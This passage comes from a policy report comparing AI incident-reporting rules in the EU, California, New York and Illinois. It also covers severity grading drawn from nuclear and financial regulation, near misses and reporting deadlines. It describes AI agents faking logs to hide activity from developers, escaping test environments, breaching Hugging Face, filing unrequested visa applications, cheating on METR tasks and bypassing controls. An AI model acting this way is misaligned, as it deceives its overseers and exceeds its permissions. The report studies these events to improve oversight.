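The deception must also be aimed at the developer and serve to subvert its controls or monitoring. False entries that hide the agent's activity from the company's safety staff would meet this condition, but lying to a customer about whether a task was finished would not.

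A third condition excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. If researchers had set up the log to see whether the agent would tamper with it, the company would not have to report any tampering. The exclusion doesn't cover every event during a test. Arnold and Llerena argue that a test of hacking skill on a specific task is not designed to elicit an unexpected attack on a real company.

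The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. The agent must act in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies again. A few false log entries don't obviously make a disaster on that scale more likely. They might if the agent was hiding an attempt to copy itself, but the developer would have to investigate to find out. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this kind of information, so the law should not require a company to have it before reporting.

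Requiring all four conditions also makes a report less likely than requiring any one alone. If a company's lawyer thought each condition was 70% likely to be met, and treated them as independent, the chance of meeting all four would be 24%.

### The OECD's wider terms

The Commission's draft cites definitions from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The definitions cover events with and without harm. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and it doesn't have to be serious. A serious AI incident involves death or a serious form of one of these harms. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which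 includes most near misses.

The OECD defines a serious incident much as the EU does, but counts a violation of rights only if it is serious. The Commission's draft would therefore bring the EU closer to the OECD on this point. The consultation notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), lists alignment with the OECD's work as one aim. The OECD's definitions are meant for collecting comparable information and do not oblige companies to report anything.

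### Five invented events

The differences are easier to see in specific cases. Assume that the EU's postponed high-risk rules apply, that the AI companies involved have signed the Code of Practice, and that the following events occur:

- An AI medical device made by a specialist firm misses a tumour, and the patient dies after late treatment.
- Thieves copy the weights of a frontier model, and nobody has yet used them to cause harm.
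- A hiring tool marks down thousands of applicants with disabilities.
- An agent built on an unreleased frontier model breaks out of its test environment and reaches the internet. Staff stop it before it does anything there.
- A general chatbot built on a frontier model encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, and the user dies by suicide.

| Event | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 with the Code | State laws | OECD term |
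|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed tumour** | Serious incident, but the maker reports it under medical device rules | Only if a covered general-purpose model contributed | No | Serious incident |
| **Stolen weights** | No | Yes | Not unless death or injury follows | Probably a hazard |
| **Biased hiring tool** | Yes | Only if a covered general-purpose model contributed | No | Incident, probably serious |
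| **Agent leaves its test environment** | No | Unclear | Probably not | Hazard |
| **Chatbot and suicide** | Not for a general chatbot | Yes, if the model was reasonably likely to have contributed | Probably not | Serious incident |

The state laws don't clearly require a report of any of these events. The missed tumour wouldn't be reportable even if the model were more powerful, because a wrong answer is not a loss of control. The same is probably true of the chatbot, since "loss of control" is an odd description of a chatbot answering messages in the ordinary way. But the definition doesn't rule out that reading, and a lawyer for the family might argue that the company had lost control of a model that ignored its safety training.

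In the EU, whether the chatbot case must be reported depends on causation. The developer could read what the model wrote in the logs, but may know little about the user's health, family or previous suicide attempts. It would have to decide whether the model was reasonably likely to have contributed to the harm, without being able to know for certain.

It is unclear whether the Code requires the developer to report the agent's escape, because breaking out of the developer's own test environment may not count as a "serious cybersecurity breach". The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agent had attacked another company. In the US states, the escape would fall within the deception category only if the agent had tried to hide its activity from the developer.

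### Why the definitions are narrow

California's legislators deliberately chose a narrow law. They had passed a stricter bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after strong opposition from the industry. A July 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. The bill's threshold was then more than 100 deaths, which the final text lowered. In the law's findings, legislators also said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies with less advanced models. *Is one death from AI too many?* (La, 2026) reports that Newsom presented the law as a balance between protecting communities and allowing the industry to thrive.

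Caution also makes sense for practical reasons. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest test tasks. If a company ran an agent 5 million times a month, and the agent tried to get around a control in one run out of 10,000, a duty to report every attempt would produce 500 reports a month from that company alone. Most would describe behaviour that officials already knew about, and staff might miss the one that revealed something new.

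Death and injury are also relatively easy to recognise. A company can face penalties for failing to report, so it needs to know in advance what the duty covers. If a rule required reports of any "concerning behaviour", developers would not know what counted, and cautious ones would probably report everything.

Arnold and Llerena reply that existing reports require little more than a date and a short description, so each extra one is very little work for a company. They would keep narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures and use wider ones for basic notices. Companies could combine reports of similar events, and regulators could stop requiring reports of a kind of event once they understood it well. They also point out that if only mass deaths or enormous damage trigger a report, the government will usually know about the event already.

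A narrow definition is easiest to justify where a broader one would produce more reports than a regulator could handle. That reasoning doesn't justify the conditions in the deception category, which are hard to apply as well as narrow. Legislators could keep the number of reports manageable by listing events that a developer can observe directly, such as an agent entering another organisation's computers without permission or model weights leaving the developer's servers. A developer can usually establish that these events happened without judging what the model intended or how much it increased the risk of a catastrophe.

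### Proposals to change the definition

In August 2026, after its models breached Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company limited these incidents to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose the third party's confidential information.

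Because the proposal uses the word "could", an event would be reportable even if it had harmed nobody. The proposal is otherwise narrow, and appears to leave out an agent that destroys another company's files without exposing them and one that disables its developer's monitoring. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit noted that the warnings also let OpenAI advertise how capable its unreleased models are. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, which left little time to act on it.

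In November, Newsom's administration published recommendations that included expanding incident reporting. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also calls for baseline safety standards set by the state and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It does not propose a new definition of "critical safety incident".

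Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a more specific proposal, Assembly Bill 1, on 7 December 2026. It would lower the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending that law. Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the current threshold. The bill would expand the definition of critical safety incidents to include the losses of control that companies disclosed over the summer, and shorten the deadlines for reporting them.

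The lower figure would not change the weights and loss-of-control categories, which already apply after a single injury. In the catastrophe category, it would mainly add smaller attacks, such as a poisoning that kills one person after a model gave expert help with a chemical weapon. It could matter more in the deception category, where a model's behaviour would have to show a greater risk of only one death or serious injury instead of more than 50, which is much easier to establish.

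Even so, the lower figure alone would not cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody, unless the agent also deceived its developer. The bill relies on its separate expansion to losses of control to cover such a break-in. The lower figure also would not cover the chatbot suicide if the bill keeps SB 53's list of dangerous conduct, because that list does not clearly include encouraging someone's suicidal thoughts.

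According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would also lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses, and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, as a catastrophic risk. A definition that starts at one death would also widen the risk assessments behind large developers' safety frameworks and internal-use summaries, unless the bill defines the term separately for incident reports.

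Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems. The bill can move forward when the Legislature returns in January 2027. Congress could still intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced the draft.

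## Sorting incidents by severity

A legal definition determines which events a developer must report, while a grading scheme sorts events into severity tiers, each with its own deadline or reporting requirements, so that fatal accidents get attention before minor faults. The EU AI Act does this in a basic way by setting shorter deadlines for some serious incidents than for others. Nuclear safety and finance have more developed schemes, and several researchers have proposed schemes for AI.

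### What a grade measures

An incident's magnitude is how far the harm spreads, measured by the number of people it reaches, the money they lose, and the number of countries it affects. Its severity is how badly it hurts each victim. A fault that locks 10 million people out of a chatbot for ten minutes has a large magnitude and low severity, while a dosing error that kills one patient has a small magnitude and high severity.

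An event that does almost no damage can also reveal future danger. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications during testing. Nobody processed them, so a severity grade based on harm would be close to zero, but the filings showed that an agent could act on a live government service without instructions.

Legal thresholds often combine magnitude and severity. The state laws' threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries requires many victims and grave harm to each. A fault that cost 100,000 people $500 each would do $50 million of damage, far below the alternative threshold of $1 billion.

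Severity also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) treat irreversibility as a separate criterion in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They ask in turn whether people can contain the event, regain control, repair the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. For example, a company that retrains a model after it produced fake intimate images of real people still can't recall the images.

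To compare different kinds of harm, a scheme needs written examples for each level. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses five levels with examples for ten kinds of harm. Its top level includes more than a million deaths, property damage of at least $100 billion and, for privacy, a total surveillance state. Putting these on the same level is a value judgement, but the written examples allow readers to see it and object.

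The distance between levels also matters. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six levels, and the steps between their upper limits widen. Before rounding, the second level's limit is 34 times the first's, and the sixth's is 233 times the fifth's. Such wide steps suit planning for catastrophes, but a regulator using them would find most of its reports in the bottom one or two levels. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes this problem in incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Analysts had rated 96% of them negligible or minor, so weighting them by severity did little to distinguish them.

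### How criteria combine

Suppose a scheme has three criteria, such as the number of victims, the financial loss and the number of countries affected, and one incident in ten meets each of them independently. Out of 1,000 incidents, about 271 would meet at least one criterion, 28 would meet at least two, and only one would meet all three. Real criteria overlap, since an incident with many victims usually costs a lot of money, so the real figures would be closer together. The number of criteria an incident must meet can still matter more than the exact thresholds.

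If an incident has to meet only one criterion, the scheme catches events that are extreme in a single way, such as a death that causes no financial loss, but one badly chosen criterion can let in thousands of trivial reports. Requiring every criterion reduces the number of reports but misses events that are extreme in only one way, as the state laws' deception category does.

Adding up separate severity scores can rank a minor incident above a fatal one. Suppose raters score injury, cost and geographic spread from 0 to 5 each. A fatal dosing error in one hospital might get 5, 0 and 0, for a total of 5. A billing fault that irritates customers in several countries might get 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6.

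Adding severity ratings together is also doubtful. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates severity from 0 to 5, and uses the ratings only to rank incidents. The step from 1 to 2 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5, so two incidents rated 2 can't be assumed to equal one rated 4.

A scheme that uses only the highest score can miss an event that does moderate harm in several ways. Gomez and colleagues found this when they applied their criteria to real cases of mass-produced sexual deepfakes and of psychological harm from chatbots. Each case reached Level 3 out of 5 in several categories but Level 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe. A rule that requires an incident to meet any two thresholds from a list accounts for such combinations without adding ranks together.

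### The nuclear scale

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990. In the IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents", Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and events with no safety significance are Level 0. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. For large releases of radioactive material, the boundaries between Levels 4, 5, 6 and 7 are roughly 500, 5,000 and 50,000 terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. The 1986 Chernobyl accident is rated Level 7, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident Level 5, and a single death from radiation Level 4.

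Raters assess each event in three areas and use the highest result. The areas are harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a plant, and weakening of the safeguards that engineers call "defence in depth". In the manual's example, a reactor fire released the equivalent of 1,300 to 2,300 terabecquerels. Nobody received a dose high enough even for Level 3, but the release alone put the fire at Level 5.

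The upper levels depend on the amount released because a fast evacuation can keep doses low even after a very serious accident. An AI scale that counted only victims would give a developer's serious mistake a low severity rating if a hospital's staff had reacted quickly enough to limit the harm.

At the lower levels, the radiation dose sets a minimum grade, which the number of people exposed can raise. For doses too small to cause direct injury, the grade rises by one level if at least ten people receive them and by two if at least 100 do, but no further. If 15 members of the public each receive 20 millisieverts, the event starts at Level 2 and rises to Level 3. If only one of them receives that dose and the other 14 receive between 1 and 10 millisieverts, it stays at Level 2.

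The scale also grades failures that hurt nobody. For facilities such as research reactors and fuel plants, raters first ask how bad the outcome could be if every safeguard failed. They then count the independent safeguards that remained to prevent that outcome.

| Independent safeguards left | Worst outcome at Levels 5–7 | Worst outcome at Levels 3–4 | Worst outcome at Levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
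| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Raters can add a level if the event reveals poor procedures, a weak safety culture or a shared cause behind several failures. A harmless event cannot go above Level 3, one level below the rating for a death. Safeguards count separately only if they are independent, so two alarms that work through the same automatic lock count as one. Each safeguard should also fail no more than about once in every 100 times it is needed.

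The IAEA says the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale is for communicating with the public and warns against using it to decide what operators must report or how to respond to an emergency. It also advises against using the scale to compare countries' safety records, partly because raters don't apply the boundary between Levels 0 and 1 consistently. The scale excludes malicious acts, which seriously limits its use as a model for AI. The MIT data in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* include 567 incidents involving malicious actors, more than in any other category.

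### "Major" incidents in finance

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on technology failures in the financial sector, banks, insurers and other financial firms must decide only whether an incident is "major", and report it if it is. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out the test for "major".

The incident must first affect critical services. After that, a successful malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss is enough to make it major. Any other incident has to meet at least two of six thresholds:

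- **Clients and transactions:** it affects more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 of them. Similar tests apply to transactions and business partners.
- **Reputation:** the media cover it, for example, or different clients complain repeatedly.
- **Duration:** it lasts more than 24 hours, or a critical service is down for more than two.
- **Geography:** it has an impact in at least two EU countries.
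- **Data:** it damages data in a way that harms the firm's business goals or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
- **Cost:** it costs the firm more than €100,000.

Suppose a payment app fails for three hours and affects 9% of a bank's 500,000 clients, all in one country. The outage meets the duration threshold but not the client threshold. If the losses are small and nobody complains, the outage isn't major. If a newspaper then writes about it, the outage also meets the reputation threshold and becomes major, although the failure itself hasn't changed.

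The 100,000-client threshold matters mainly for large firms. At a bank with 4 million clients, a fault that affects 3% of them reaches 120,000 people and meets this threshold, even though 3% is well below the percentage threshold.

Incidents with the same apparent root cause also count as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months and together meet the test. A company therefore gains little by treating one continuing fault as a series of small incidents. Most firms must check for such recurring incidents every month.

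DORA deals separately with cyber threats that have not yet caused an incident. A threat is "significant" if it could affect critical functions, is very likely to materialise and would meet certain thresholds if it did. Firms may report such threats but don't have to. Grading incidents is difficult even with detailed rules. Many respondents to the public consultation called the method too complex and said that reporting made it harder to manage an incident.

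### Proposals for AI

Wei and Heim's framework for designing reporting systems has seven dimensions, including the system's purpose, who reports to whom, whether reporting is mandatory and how far a risk has materialised. They don't propose a severity scale, but they divide the progress of a risk into four useful stages. If a prescribing tool confuses milligrams with micrograms, the fault is a hazard. Once a hospital uses the tool on patients, there is a hazardous situation. If a nurse catches an overdose, that is a near miss, and if a patient is injured, that is a harm event. A regulator could open a different reporting channel for each stage.

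*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) defines an incident entirely by what it reveals about the threat a model poses. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakens a claim in that argument would be a reportable incident. Suppose a company has claimed that its model can't meaningfully help someone without cybersecurity training to attack critical infrastructure. If the company then found the model coaching such a person through an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to report this whether or not the attack cut off power.

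Ortega's main argument for this approach is that companies would do much of the classification in advance. Under the OECD's definition of a hazard, by contrast, staff on call at night would have to judge whether harm was plausible, and they may lack the expertise. Other dangerous industries already report weakened safeguards. In 2024, a US nuclear operator notified its regulator that a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core would melt.

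Ortega acknowledges that the proposal gives companies a reason to make as few claims as possible. One suggested remedy is for the government to review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Ortega leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. The proposal doesn't rank incidents, but a regulator could rank them by the importance of the claim they weaken. An event that undermines the overall conclusion about cyber risk is more serious than one that casts doubt on a single test.

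Gomez and colleagues offer a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event go directly to the highest level even if nobody is hurt: a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the escape of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. This is based on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must always report a case of smallpox. The flowchart also groups small incidents that share a cause, as DORA does. When the researchers applied it to ten incidents, it escalated five, produced a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. The discarded incidents included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which was a near miss, even though the flowchart includes a test for near misses.

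Some harms do not occur as a single event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Treating this as an incident would trigger a constant alert, but requiring a distinct event would leave such harms unreported. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies agree on how to measure these harms and report abnormal changes, much as banks watch for unusual fraud losses. A rise from 0.07% to 0.1% would mean about 200,000 more people with these risk factors.

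Regulators benefit from using the same severity scheme, whichever one they choose. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that the two main public databases of AI incidents classify harm differently, which makes their records hard to compare. The EU and the US states would create the same problem if each invented its own tiers.

### The case for reporting near misses

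Wei and Heim cite a 2016 hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. There were four to five harmless incidents for every harmful one, but more than 80 for every one that caused major harm, so a ratio of near misses to accidents means little without a definition of which accidents count.

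The same caution applies to a more famous estimate, also cited by Wei and Heim, that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. They trace it to a 2001 publication on health care by Shojania and colleagues. The number 300 appeared in safety work as early as 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. On those figures, accidents without injury outnumber those with injury by only ten to one. Later safety researchers have disputed Heinrich's ratio because they can't check his original records and because the proportions differ between kinds of accident.

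These figures all come from outside AI. They suggest that harmless AI failures are likely to far outnumber harmful ones, but a regulator can't use them to predict how many reports to expect.

Near misses are useful because luck often determines whether a fault hurts someone. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that industries can reduce harmful events by reducing near misses. But the most common near misses may have different causes from the worst accidents. For example, a company could prevent thousands of small shortcuts by its coding agents without learning anything about how a thief might copy its model weights.

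GovAI recommended in September 2026 that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its brief points out that even the limited, voluntary investigations prompted by that year's escapes by AI agents identified concrete ways to build safer systems. GovAI also wants independent investigations of "sufficiently serious" near misses, which would require some way of grading them.

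The main objection, which also favours narrow legal definitions, is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. At the hospital study's ratio, an authority that now receives 100 reports of harmful incidents would receive about 450 more. At 300 to one, it would receive 30,000 more.

Supporters reply that less serious events don't need full reports. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine reports of similar events, and add that many of these reports could also be periodic and anonymous. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reports mandatory for events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary for near misses.

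Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. Wei and Heim describe a confidential US aviation scheme that has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. A similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers compete fiercely and guard their technical details, so they may join at a low rate, as railway companies did.

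Short reports in batches are more promising, but they lose detail. A quarterly table might show that agents bypassed a control 41 times but not why, and Wei and Heim note that near-miss reports need enough context to be useful for learning. The table could still show a sudden rise, and the authority could then ask for the full records of a few cases if the developer had kept them.

The objection is therefore strong against a rule that requires a full report on every near miss, but much weaker against one that first sorts near misses by severity. Under the second rule, a developer could file an individual report when only one safeguard prevented a catastrophe, send regular totals for less dangerous failures, and choose whether to report the rest.

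### Six events graded in two ways

The following example uses a simplified version of the nuclear scale. Minor harm that the victim soon recovers from starts at Level 1, serious injury or a comparable loss at Level 3, and a death at Level 4. Because software can reach far more people than a radioactive source, the grade rises by one level at 100 victims and by two at 10,000. Failed safeguards get a separate grade from the IAEA's table above, and the incident receives the higher of the two grades.

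| Invented event | Harm alone | Worst outcome and safeguards left | Harm plus failed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refund error:** a chatbot misstates a shop's policy, and 400 customers lose $20 each | 2 | Level 3; none left | 2 |
| **Deleted records:** an agent wipes a small firm's customer records, and staff restore them from a backup that day | 1 | Level 3; one left | **2** |
| **Overdose caught:** a hospital's AI tool recommends ten times the right dose, and a nurse notices | 0 | Level 4; one left | **2** |
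| **Pathogen advice:** a model gives a user detailed help with a dangerous virus, and only a DNA supplier's checks could still stop the user | 0 | Level 5 or above; one left | **3** |
| **Blocked escape:** an agent gets past one of five independent barriers around its test environment | 0 | Level 5 or above; four left | 0 |
| **Fatal crash:** a self-driving delivery van kills a pedestrian | 4 | Level 4; none left | 4 |

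Three of the six events change level when safeguards count as well as harm. Ranked by harm alone, the refund error is above every event except the crash, and the pathogen advice is no higher than the blocked escape. Counting safeguards raises the pathogen advice to just below a death but leaves the blocked escape at Level 0, so a scheme can include near misses without treating every stopped agent as an emergency.

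The grade depends on how people count safeguards. The authority should not count the user's lack of laboratory skills and equipment, because nobody designed or tested it as a protection. The model's developer might argue that the missing skills and equipment are two more safeguards, which would leave three and reduce the grade from 3 to 1.

AI safeguards are also harder to count than nuclear ones because people try to defeat them. A classifier that misses 1% of dangerous requests roughly meets the IAEA's standard of one failure in 100. But if an attacker rewords a request 100 times and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one will get through about 63% of the time. An AI severity scheme should give full credit only to safeguards that withstand repeated attempts.

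### Gaming and early mistakes

Companies have a reason to choose a lower severity tier if a higher one brings more work and attention. Their freedom often extends beyond choosing the tier. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts.

Experience with other reporting rules suggests that companies exploit gaps in them. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data. Some companies relied on this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key, which made the encryption useless. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Car manufacturers similarly exploited unclear federal rules by denying that faults were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for a fault it had said was unrelated to safety.

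Precise thresholds are harder to dispute, but companies can still choose estimates that fall just below them. DORA allows firms to estimate their losses, so one that expects to lose between €90,000 and €130,000 might report the lower figure. To make this harder, a report should include the facts behind the grade, such as how many users the incident affected and which safeguards failed, so that the authority can work out the grade itself. The IAEA's event form already requires an explanation of each rating.

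Honest companies also misjudge incidents because they know little at first. On Monday, an agent may appear to have opened one customer's contact details. By Thursday, the company may learn from the logs that the agent copied those of 80,000 people, which would raise the event from Level 1 to Level 3 in the example above. The IAEA recommends a provisional rating, usually based on what has actually happened so far, then a final rating with an explanation of any change.

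That approach suits a scale for informing the public, but it may be too cautious when the grade determines how quickly officials respond. Suppose treating a minor incident as serious wastes one day of work, while treating a serious one as minor does as much damage as losing 20 days. The company should then choose the higher grade whenever the chance that the incident is serious exceeds about 5%. It also needs an easy way to correct the grade afterwards. Under DORA, a firm that reported an incident as major can later tell the authority that the incident never met the criteria.

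An incident's severity grade may also need to change because of events elsewhere. The Hugging Face breach, for example, looked like one company's mistake until the similar cases that Matias and Zhang describe became known. A monthly check like DORA's could find repeated failures within a single company, but only an authority that receives reports from every company could connect failures across the industry.

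## Reporting deadlines and staged reports

After classifying an event and judging how serious it is, a developer must report it within a deadline that ranges from 24 hours to 15 days under the AI laws. Each law also defines when the deadline starts running, and that starting point can shift the due date by more than the difference between a short deadline and a long one.

### The deadlines in each law

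| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 73:** high-risk systems | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | Awareness of the incident |
| **EU AI Act, Article 55:** general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Not stated |
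| **Code of Practice:** the same models, if the developer has signed | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other harms. Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Awareness that the model was involved |
| **California** | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger of death or serious injury | Discovery of the incident |
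| **New York** | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief |
| **Illinois** | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Facts that support a reasonable belief |

The deadlines in Article 73 of the EU AI Act are outer limits. A company that establishes a likely cause on day 1 must report immediately rather than wait until day 15. These deadlines will matter in practice from December 2027 at the earliest.

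The two-day limit applies to power cuts and also to a "widespread infringement", which is, roughly, a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms people in several member countries. If the hiring tool from the earlier examples rejected disabled applicants only in France, its developer would have up to 15 days to report it, but might have only two if the same fault affected applicants in France, Spain and Poland.

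Developers have more time to report a death than an infrastructure failure. A plausible reason is that a failing power grid can do further damage while officials wait for the report, whereas doctors may need days to work out why a patient died.

Unlike the other deadlines, the 24-hour rule in the three states requires the developer to tell whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, which may not be the office that handles AI incidents. The law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a developer that has alerted the police must still report to New York's AI office within 72 hours.

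The 24-hour emergency rule also applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, which usually means that someone has been hurt. Suppose a developer learns that criminals plan to use its stolen model to attack a hospital tomorrow. The danger is imminent, but the rule probably doesn't apply if nobody has been injured yet.

### When the clock starts

Suppose an agent built on a frontier model controls robots in a warehouse, and one of the robots breaks a worker's arm. The warehouse tells the developer on day 0. On day 2, engineers find logs showing that the agent ignored a command to stop. The developer's lawyers take until day 20 to conclude that this was a "loss of control".

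Illinois's 72-hour limit runs from when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The logs probably provide those facts on day 2, so the report is due on day 5. California's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident but doesn't specify how certain the company must be. The report is due on day 17 if the company discovered the incident on day 2, and on day 35 if it discovered it on day 20. The meaning of "discovering" therefore changes the deadline by 18 days, which is more than the 12-day difference between a 72-hour limit and a 15-day limit.

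New York's wording is harder to interpret. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a report within 72 hours of "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. It doesn't specify which moment starts the 72 hours if the two differ, so the report on the warehouse injury could be due on either day 5 or day 23.

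A developer could argue that it may use the later date. The passage on reasonable belief would then matter only when a company never reached a determination, and a company could extend its deadline by postponing the meeting where it decides. Using the earlier date avoids this problem, but the reference to a determination would then have little effect, because a company will rarely reach one before it has facts to support it.

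The law's history supports the earlier date. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) described a deadline that ran only from a determination that an incident had occurred. The final text, which the governor signed in March 2026, adds reasonable belief, and legislators would have had little reason to add it if companies could ignore it. The New York State Senate's announcement of the original signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, also describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. A cautious company should plan for day 5. New York's new AI office can make rules and could settle the question before the law takes effect in January 2027.

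Article 73's time limits run from when the developer "becomes aware of the serious incident". By definition, an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm, so it is unclear whether the limits can start before the developer knows the cause. If they couldn't, they would be pointless, since a developer that knows the cause must report immediately anyway. The limits make sense only if they start earlier, when the developer knows about the harm and has some reason to think its system was involved.

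The article also mentions when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, "where applicable". This probably refers to cases where a deployer can't reach the developer and has to report the incident itself. But an authority could read it to mean that the developer's deadline runs from when a hospital or employer first notices the problem. On that reading, a deployer that took a week to pass on the news of a death would leave the developer three of its ten days. In its draft guidance, the Commission reduces this risk by expecting deployers to tell the developer within 24 hours, as Taylor Wessing explains.

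### Reporting in stages

A single report has to be either early or complete. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, avoids this choice by splitting the report into stages:

1. **Within 24 hours:** an early warning that states, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
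2. **Within 72 hours:** a notification with a first assessment of severity and impact.
3. **On request:** an intermediate report on how the response is going.
4. **Within one month of the notification:** a final report.

In the text on Springlex (2022), the deadlines for the warning and the notification both run from when the organisation becomes aware of a significant incident. The notification deadline falls 48 hours after the warning deadline. If the organisation is still dealing with the incident when the final report is due, it sends a progress report instead, and sends the final report within a month of when it finishes.

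An organisation can send the early warning before it knows an incident's impact, even if the incident may turn out not to be significant, according to *Harmonised notification process* from ILR, Luxembourg's regulator. The definition of a significant incident also includes some events that have not yet done damage. An outline from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers events that "could cause" severe disruption or financial loss.

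In return, the authority should respond within 24 hours of the early warning where possible. Under this duty, set out in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, it gives initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, guidance. Governments should also make sure that reporting doesn't take staff away from handling the incident, according to the directive's introductory text in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*. These provisions give a company some reason to see its first report as a request for help. The details may still change, since amendments to NIS2 were under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

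Among the AI rules, the Code of Practice comes closest to this model. Under its safety chapter, which *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reproduces, a signatory sends an initial report with the basic facts, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and submits a final report analyzing the root cause. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the signatory may cover them in the reports on the first one.

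The 60-day period for the final report begins when the incident is resolved, and the company has a good deal of control over that date. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A company that wants to delay its final report could keep an incident open, though it would have to keep sending updates. The Commission's template for these models also lacks a field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

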